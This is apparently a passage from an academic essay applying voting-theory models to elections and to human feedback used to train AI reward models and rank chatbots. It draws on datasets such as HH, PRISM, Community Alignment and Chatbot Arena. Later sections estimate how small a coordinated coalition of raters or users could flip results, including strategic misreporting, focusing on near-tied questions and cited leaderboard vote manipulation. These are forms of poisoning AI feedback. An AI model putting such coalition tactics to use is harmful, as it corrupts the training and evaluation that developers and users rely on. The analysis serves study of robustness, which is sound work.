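In *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006), Regenwetter, Grofman, Marley and Tsetlin criticised impartial culture for assuming that every head-to-head contest is exactly tied in expectation, which makes majority cycles unusually common. They found hardly any cycles in the surveys and ballots they studied. This is evidence against the assumption of expected ties, but not against independence, because a slight tilt in independent votes is enough to make cycles rare.

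Tideman and Plassmann compared models by how well they matched the shares of the six possible rankings in three-candidate elections. The best fit came from a spatial model, which represents voters and candidates as points and assumes that voters prefer the candidates closest to them. Left-wing voters, for instance, rarely rank a right-wing candidate above a centrist, a pattern that impartial culture cannot represent.

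A good fit of this kind doesn't determine the coalition threshold, because the spatial model is compatible with either one, depending on what stays fixed between elections. Suppose voters' positions on a left–right line follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and two candidates stand at −1 and +1. Each expects half the vote, and with a million independent voters the typical lead is about 1,000, or √n. If the candidate on the right moves to 1.1, the other expects 52 per cent of the vote and a lead of about 40,000. If candidates' positions vary this much from one election to the next, the typical lead grows in proportion to n rather than √n.

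#### The map of elections

Szufa and colleagues' map of elections compares many models at once. For each election, it records how often voters rank each candidate in each position. The distance between two elections is the difference between their frequency tables after their candidates are matched as closely as possible. An algorithm then draws the elections as points on a plane so that similar ones are close together.

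Szufa and colleagues place real elections on a map that also marks where Mallows and urn elections would fall. Four artificial elections serve as landmarks. In the first, all voters agree; in the second, every ranking is equally common; in the third, called antagonism, two equal blocs hold opposite rankings; and in the fourth, voters agree only on which half of the candidates is better. Real elections rarely appear near antagonism, so the most extreme form of polarization seems to be uncommon in the researchers' data.

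The frequencies determine every candidate's score under plurality, Borda and the other scoring rules, but they don't show how positions combine on individual ballots. If an electorate is divided equally between the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, each candidate is first, second and third on a third of the ballots, as when all six rankings are equally common. The two electorates are identical on the map, even though a beats b by two to one in the first and ties with b in the second. The frequencies also don't show how many people rank c first and b second, which is the number of potential recruits in the 45–45–10 contest.

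The elections on these maps have 10 candidates and 100 voters. With 100 independent voters, chance moves a share of 45 per cent by about five points. The maps therefore can't distinguish expected shares of 45–45–10 from 45.5–44.5–10, although the coalition needed in an electorate of a million differs about tenfold between them. An election's position on the map also doesn't show whether its shares would be the same next time. Durand's tests on film ratings and FairVote ballots have a similar limit because they compare voting rules, not margins at different electorate sizes.

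### Measurements that separate the models

Repeated votes by the same population on the same options provide what a single profile lacks. Three measurements are enough to distinguish the main cases:

| Measurement | How to calculate it | Independent balanced votes in the 45–45–10 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage | The mean of a's lead over b across the votes | Near zero |
| Spread of results | The standard deviation of that lead | About 949 votes |
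| Within-group correlation, ρ | How far each group's result moves around its own average, compared with independent voting | Near zero |

If only one profile is available, the agreement index that Faliszewski and colleagues use gives the average head-to-head gap, including random variation. With 96 voters, the number in their experiments, coin tosses alone produce an index of about 0.08, so a small profile can appear to have favourites when it has none.

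The effect of an average advantage depends on its size relative to the spread. Suppose a leads b by 10,000 votes on average. If the spread is 949, a coalition of 1,000 has practically no chance. If the spread is 30,000, its chance is about 2.5 per cent, only slightly below the 2.7 per cent it would have if a had no average lead. The margins from ten elections are enough to estimate the spread to within about a quarter of its value, which easily distinguishes 949 from 30,000.

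A spread of 30,000 means the variance is about 1,000 times its value under independent voting. This could happen if the 900,000 a-or-b voters live in 90 independent towns of 10,000, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each town. It could also happen if every pair of voters in the country has a correlation of about 0.0011. In the first case, a's share in a typical town moves by about 16 percentage points between votes, independently of the other towns. In the second, it moves by less than two points, but most of that movement is shared by all the towns.

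The coalition needed today is about the same size in both cases. But if the electorate grows a hundredfold by adding more towns of the same size, the typical lead rises to 300,000 votes in the first case and to 3 million in the second.

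## Which preference model fits people who give feedback to AI

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements. A rater reads a prompt and a few answers, then picks the best one or ranks them all. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. When people disagree about the best answer, we can treat the prompt as an election and the answers as its options.

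When a prompt has only two answers, nobody can gain by misreporting their preference on it, so the margin of victory is the useful measure. Several recent datasets offer up to four answers, so supporters of an unpopular answer can gain by voting for the runner-up instead, as c's supporters do in the 45–45–10 contest.

The voters in these elections come from three populations: paid raters, members of the public who take part in consultations, and ordinary users.

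### Paid raters

A paid electorate can be much smaller than its number of votes suggests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's HH dataset, which has 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters. Most of the comparisons came from 28 raters, who must have made at least 3,000 each on average. Suppose a reward model has to learn from these 28 people whether raters prefer frank answers to cautious ones. Each person's thousands of votes lean the same way, so the electorate has about 28 members. If each person is equally likely to take either side, independently of the others, three people who switch sides can change the result about two times in three.

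Companies often ask raters to apply a rubric instead of their own taste. A rubric gives the answers it favours a fixed advantage, and revising it shifts all the raters' judgments at once. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their dataset Community Alignment, collected by researchers at Meta in 2025. They told raters to rely only on personal opinion and to ignore news articles and social media trends. These instructions remove one reason for raters to vote alike, although what raters have already read can still influence them.

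Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers set targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education but missed several. For example, 69 per cent of the Indian raters were men. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The researchers then selected a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

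This kind of balance fixes the size of each group, so a lasting difference between men and women, for instance, no longer changes the result from one round to the next. Opinion within each group can still shift, and one option can still be more popular than another.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They matched the British and American samples to census data on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers without any guidelines on what makes an answer good. Participants wrote their own prompts, so only one person rated the answers to each prompt. PRISM therefore cannot show how a population splits on a question, or how closely two members of a group agree about it.

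Community Alignment is more useful here, because at least ten raters answered each of 2,582 prompts. But with ten votes, the standard error of a split is about 16 percentage points, so a 50–50 split is hard to tell from a 65–35 one. Its data come from two rounds, in April–May and September–October 2025. Any prompts that appear in both rounds could reveal swings of opinion, but the second round concentrated on groups that were scarce in the first, so the comparison would have to account for the change in the mix of raters.

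Much less is known about the raters behind commercial chatbots. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of disagreement among annotators, developers of major models almost completely stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

### Public consultations

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to choose principles for a chatbot. They recruited the participants to match the population by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. After moderation, 275 statements remained. If nearly all the votes went to those statements, each received about 139 on average.

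Polis used k-means clustering to sort the voters into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people, which add up to slightly more than the stated sample. This method can split any set of voters into groups, even if most of them hold moderate views, so the two groups are not evidence of two opposed camps.

The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that agreed. The median score was 0.70, so for half of the statements, at least 70 per cent of each group agreed. Few of these statements can have divided people evenly.

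Many statements may still have been close to rejection. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until these covered 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723, just above the median. Suppose a statement scored 0.80, with equal agreement in both groups, and its 139 votes came from the groups in proportion to their size. Five members of the smaller group could push it below the cut-off by no longer agreeing, while it would take eight members of the larger group. These coalitions need to lower the score by 0.08, and chance variation in who voted on the statement gives the score a standard error of about 0.05.

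For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and ranked four answers to each prompt. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a language model that applied the Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave. People agreed with that model about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

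OpenAI turned some of these gaps into proposed changes, reviewed them internally and adopted only some. No number of votes guaranteed a change, so a coalition could only have altered the evidence the reviewers saw.

### How evenly people split

The coalition size needed depends on how often people split almost evenly. Most feedback datasets have too few raters per question to measure this directly, but some allow a rough estimate.

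Kirk and colleagues asked their 1,500 participants to rate the importance of several qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16, so nearly everyone was on the same side of the midpoint. Ratings for value alignment roughly followed a bell curve with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26, which implies that about 56 per cent of participants were above the midpoint. That is a lead of about 180 people, whereas independent balanced votes would typically produce a lead of about 39. About 90 people would have to change sides to reverse the lead of 180.

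Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, scored answers using the OpenAI participants' own criteria, then tested the scores with 982 people on 140 prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60 per cent of comparisons, and the scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. Together, these rates imply that the average majority was no larger than about 70 to 75 per cent of people.

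If every split from 0 to 100 per cent were equally common, the average majority would be 75 per cent. A uniform spread is therefore a reasonable first guess for contested prompts, although a distribution with many more or far fewer near ties could have the same average.

The splits also depend on how much the answers differ. The original four answers to a prompt represented different points of view, but the three in the CoVal test were all versions of one popular answer. If OpenAI's 80 per cent figure counts individual comparisons, the average majority in that test was at least 80 per cent, because no fixed ranking can agree with more people than the majority's choice does.

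Some datasets show an even split only after pooling many questions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports about 23,000 judgements of which action people preferred in various scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. About 7 per cent of the responses were neutral, and the rest divided roughly evenly between actions that supported a stated preference and actions that opposed it. Raters could have split evenly on every scenario, or they could have unanimously chosen the supporting action in half of the scenarios and the opposing action in the other half.

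An even split can also go unseen when the candidate answers don't differ on the point people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users want a religious reply and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, raters can only choose between them on other grounds, such as tone or length.

### How far groups differ

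Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using nationally representative samples and everyday prompts such as requests for travel advice. Preferences varied widely within each country but had a similar distribution in all five. The researchers scored each participant on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. The scores had a single peak near the middle, with no sign of two camps.

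However, each person answered only about seven prompts on each scale. Someone who chose at random among the three answers that counted would score 0.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so some of the apparent variation between people could be chance. The researchers suggest that countries looked alike because the prompts were not political, so the result may not hold for questions about religion or elections.

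Political differences were larger for some questions in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), in which people labelled social media posts about a US election. Cramér's V, a measure of association, was 0.27 between a rater's ideology and the label "speculation", but only 0.07 between party affiliation and the label "conspiracy". Squaring V gives the share of the variation in a yes-or-no label that group membership accounts for, and so a rough within-group correlation of 0.07 for ideology and 0.005 for party affiliation.

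Those correlations would increase the variance of a vote only if the groups' leanings or sizes changed between votes, and one round of labels can't show whether they do. The posts also weren't chatbot answers, so these figures only suggest what correlations to expect in AI feedback.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which introduced the HUMAINE ranking of language models, found that rankings varied more with age than with politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. People over 55 called 12.5 per cent of comparisons a tie, compared with 9.7 per cent among those aged 18 to 34.

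A small shift in opinion can swap the ranks of two closely matched models, so a difference in rank doesn't show how many votes caused it. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that groups differ substantially in which of two models they prefer. But one ethnic group in its HUMAINE data has only 1,392 votes, an average of about 13 for each pair of the 15 models the paper compares. With so few votes, two groups can easily favour opposite models by chance.

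### Ordinary users and public rankings

Nobody sets quotas for how many ordinary users from each group give feedback, so a news story or a new product can bring in many similar people at once and change the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 per cent of younger users and 40 per cent of older users prefer answer a to answer b, and the two groups are usually equal in size. If the younger group grows to 55 per cent of a million users, answer a leads by 20,000 votes. If users instead voted independently and were equally likely to choose either answer, the lead would typically be about 1,000.

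Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the votes whose removal would most easily change the top model in several such rankings. After finding a promising set of votes, they recalculated the ranking without them to confirm the change. Their method can miss smaller sets, so the true minimum may be lower than these figures:

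| Ranking, with human voters | Votes, n | Removals that change the leader | √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 240 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 102 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 173 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 156 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 58 |

In all four arenas, the leader's advantage depends on fewer than √n votes. The exception is MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters and compares only six models.

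These removals were the most damaging ones available. In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and such upsets have an unusually large effect on the scores. A real coalition can't delete other people's votes, so it would have to add votes instead. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred manipulated votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings. A few hundred is also below √n, which is about 1,300.

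Near ties at the top are not evidence that users vote independently. When dozens of models compete, the top two are likely to be close even if opinion swings from week to week. The swings would change which model leads, but the lead could stay small.

#### What the ranking method assumes

Chatbot Arena calculates its ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers also use to train reward models. It gives each language model i a score θᵢ and sets the probability that a voter prefers model i to model j at

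1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Every voter who compares the same two models therefore has the same probability of preferring the first. The standard fitting method also treats all votes as independent. If votes are correlated, the scores may still describe average opinion among the people who voted, but the ranking will seem more certain than it is. For example, if voters belong to groups of 1,000 with a within-group correlation of 0.01, the variance is 11 times as large as under independence, and confidence intervals should be 3.3 times as wide.

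Hitzig and colleagues' error bars in *CoVal* account for correlation among each person's answers, but not between different people's answers.

### Choosing among ten thousand questions

A coalition of people who give feedback to AI may be able to choose among thousands of questions and concentrate on those with the closest votes, whereas a coalition in an ordinary election is limited to the contests on the ballot.

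Suppose a company asks a million users 10,000 questions. On each question, 900,000 people choose between the two leading answers, and every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The formula for near ties gives a coalition of 1,000 about one chance in 900 of being able to change the result on any one question, so the coalition can expect to be able to change about 11 of the 10,000 results.

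The same people can vote on all 11, because voting on one question doesn't use up their vote on another. A coalition that only wants to decide one question, and doesn't mind which, can be much smaller because it has 10,000 to choose from. On average, one of those 10,000 has a lead of 90 votes or fewer, so about 90 people are enough. The coalition needed is still proportional to the number of voters.

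This calculation makes three assumptions that favour the coalition:

- **All members are useful on every question.** If only a tenth of them prefer a third answer and like the runner-up better than the leader, the coalition has 100 useful members and can expect to decide about one question.
- **The coalition knows which questions are close.** If it can only identify questions within one percentage point of an even split, it will find about 200 candidates and must vote on all of them to be sure of reaching the 11.
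- **Any question will do.** If it cares about only 100 of the questions, it has about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them is within reach.

The distribution of splits matters even more. If the splits followed a bell curve around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of five points, a coalition could change the outcome of about 89 questions on average. If votes were independent and balanced on every question, it could change about 7,100. Correlation between questions doesn't change these averages, but it makes the actual number less predictable.

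### Few raters and one trained model

Most comparisons have only a few raters. HH and PRISM have one rater per prompt, and the CoVal criteria for each prompt come from about 17 people. If ten people choose between two answers and every split is equally likely, the chance of a 5–5 tie, which a single voter could break, is one in eleven.

Deciding the result for one prompt may have very little effect on the reward model, because it learns from all the comparisons together. If the company trains on every rating, each vote has a small effect, whether or not raters were closely split on that prompt. If it trains only on the majority choice for each prompt, a vote matters only when it changes the majority.

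Companies may have other reasons to keep all the ratings. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared ways of handling disagreement when training a model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when using only the majority choice and 0.039 when using only unanimous ratings. Keeping every rating also removes the sharp cutoff between winning and losing a prompt.

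A boundary can reappear later in training. When the reward model gives two kinds of answer almost the same score, a small coalition may be able to change which one scores higher. The company then trains the chatbot towards the higher-scoring kind, even if raters were almost evenly divided.

A reward model that learns from many prompts together also gives raters a reason to misreport when there are only two answers. A false vote on one prompt may move the model's prediction toward the rater's preference on another prompt she cares about more. A coalition could also concentrate its votes on a subject that few other raters have voted on. But honest votes on similar prompts may outweigh the coalition's. The figure of 11 questions could therefore be too high or too low for a real reward model.

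The formula for combining ratings can matter as much as the number of people. In the fuller version of CoVal, a criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If ten people give one criterion the highest rating, it has only 1.8 times the weight it would have if one person did. If each of the ten instead writes a separate version of that criterion, the versions together have ten times the weight. A shorter version of CoVal merges criteria that repeat the same idea, which removes most of this advantage.

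### Matching the models to the populations

The independent model is a good approximation when the correlation between voters is at most about 1/n, where n is the number of voters. That limit is 0.06 for 17 raters, 0.007 for the 139 votes on a typical Polis statement, and one in a million for a million users. The model can therefore fit a small group of raters who are somewhat alike, but it is very unlikely to fit a large population of users.

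The best match also depends on the question:

| Population | One answer is clearly better | People disagree about values | Answers or models are almost equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Fixed advantage, often strengthened by a rubric | Independent people, each with many correlated votes | Independent and nearly balanced |
| Public consultations | Fixed advantage | Independent votes within groups of fixed size | Independent and nearly balanced |
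| Ordinary users | Fixed advantage | Shared swings and changes in the mix of users | Near ties, possibly with shared swings |

The evidence is strongest for questions with a clearly better answer. PRISM participants largely agreed about accuracy and helpfulness, and a coalition would need to include a large share of the raters to overcome that agreement, if it could at all.

The model plausibly fits paid raters who disagree about values in the open datasets, but the fit is much less certain for commercial chatbots, whose developers rarely disclose their rubrics or how they recruit raters. If opinion is nearly balanced, a coalition could affect the result with a size of about the square root of the number of people, rather than of the number of comparisons.

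Independence is a reasonable starting assumption for a consultation of 1,000 people, but a major news story could shift many of their opinions together. If the story moved opinion by five percentage points, the change would be about three times the standard error from sampling. Repeating the consultation with the same questions and quotas would help show whether such swings are common.

For ordinary users, the coalition needed on most contested questions is probably proportional to the number of users. These datasets do not track the same users' answers to the same questions over time, so this conclusion relies on the similar pattern in political elections and on the fact that, in a large electorate, a little correlation is enough to make the coalition proportional to the number of voters. We still don't know how large the swings are, and therefore what share of users a coalition would need.
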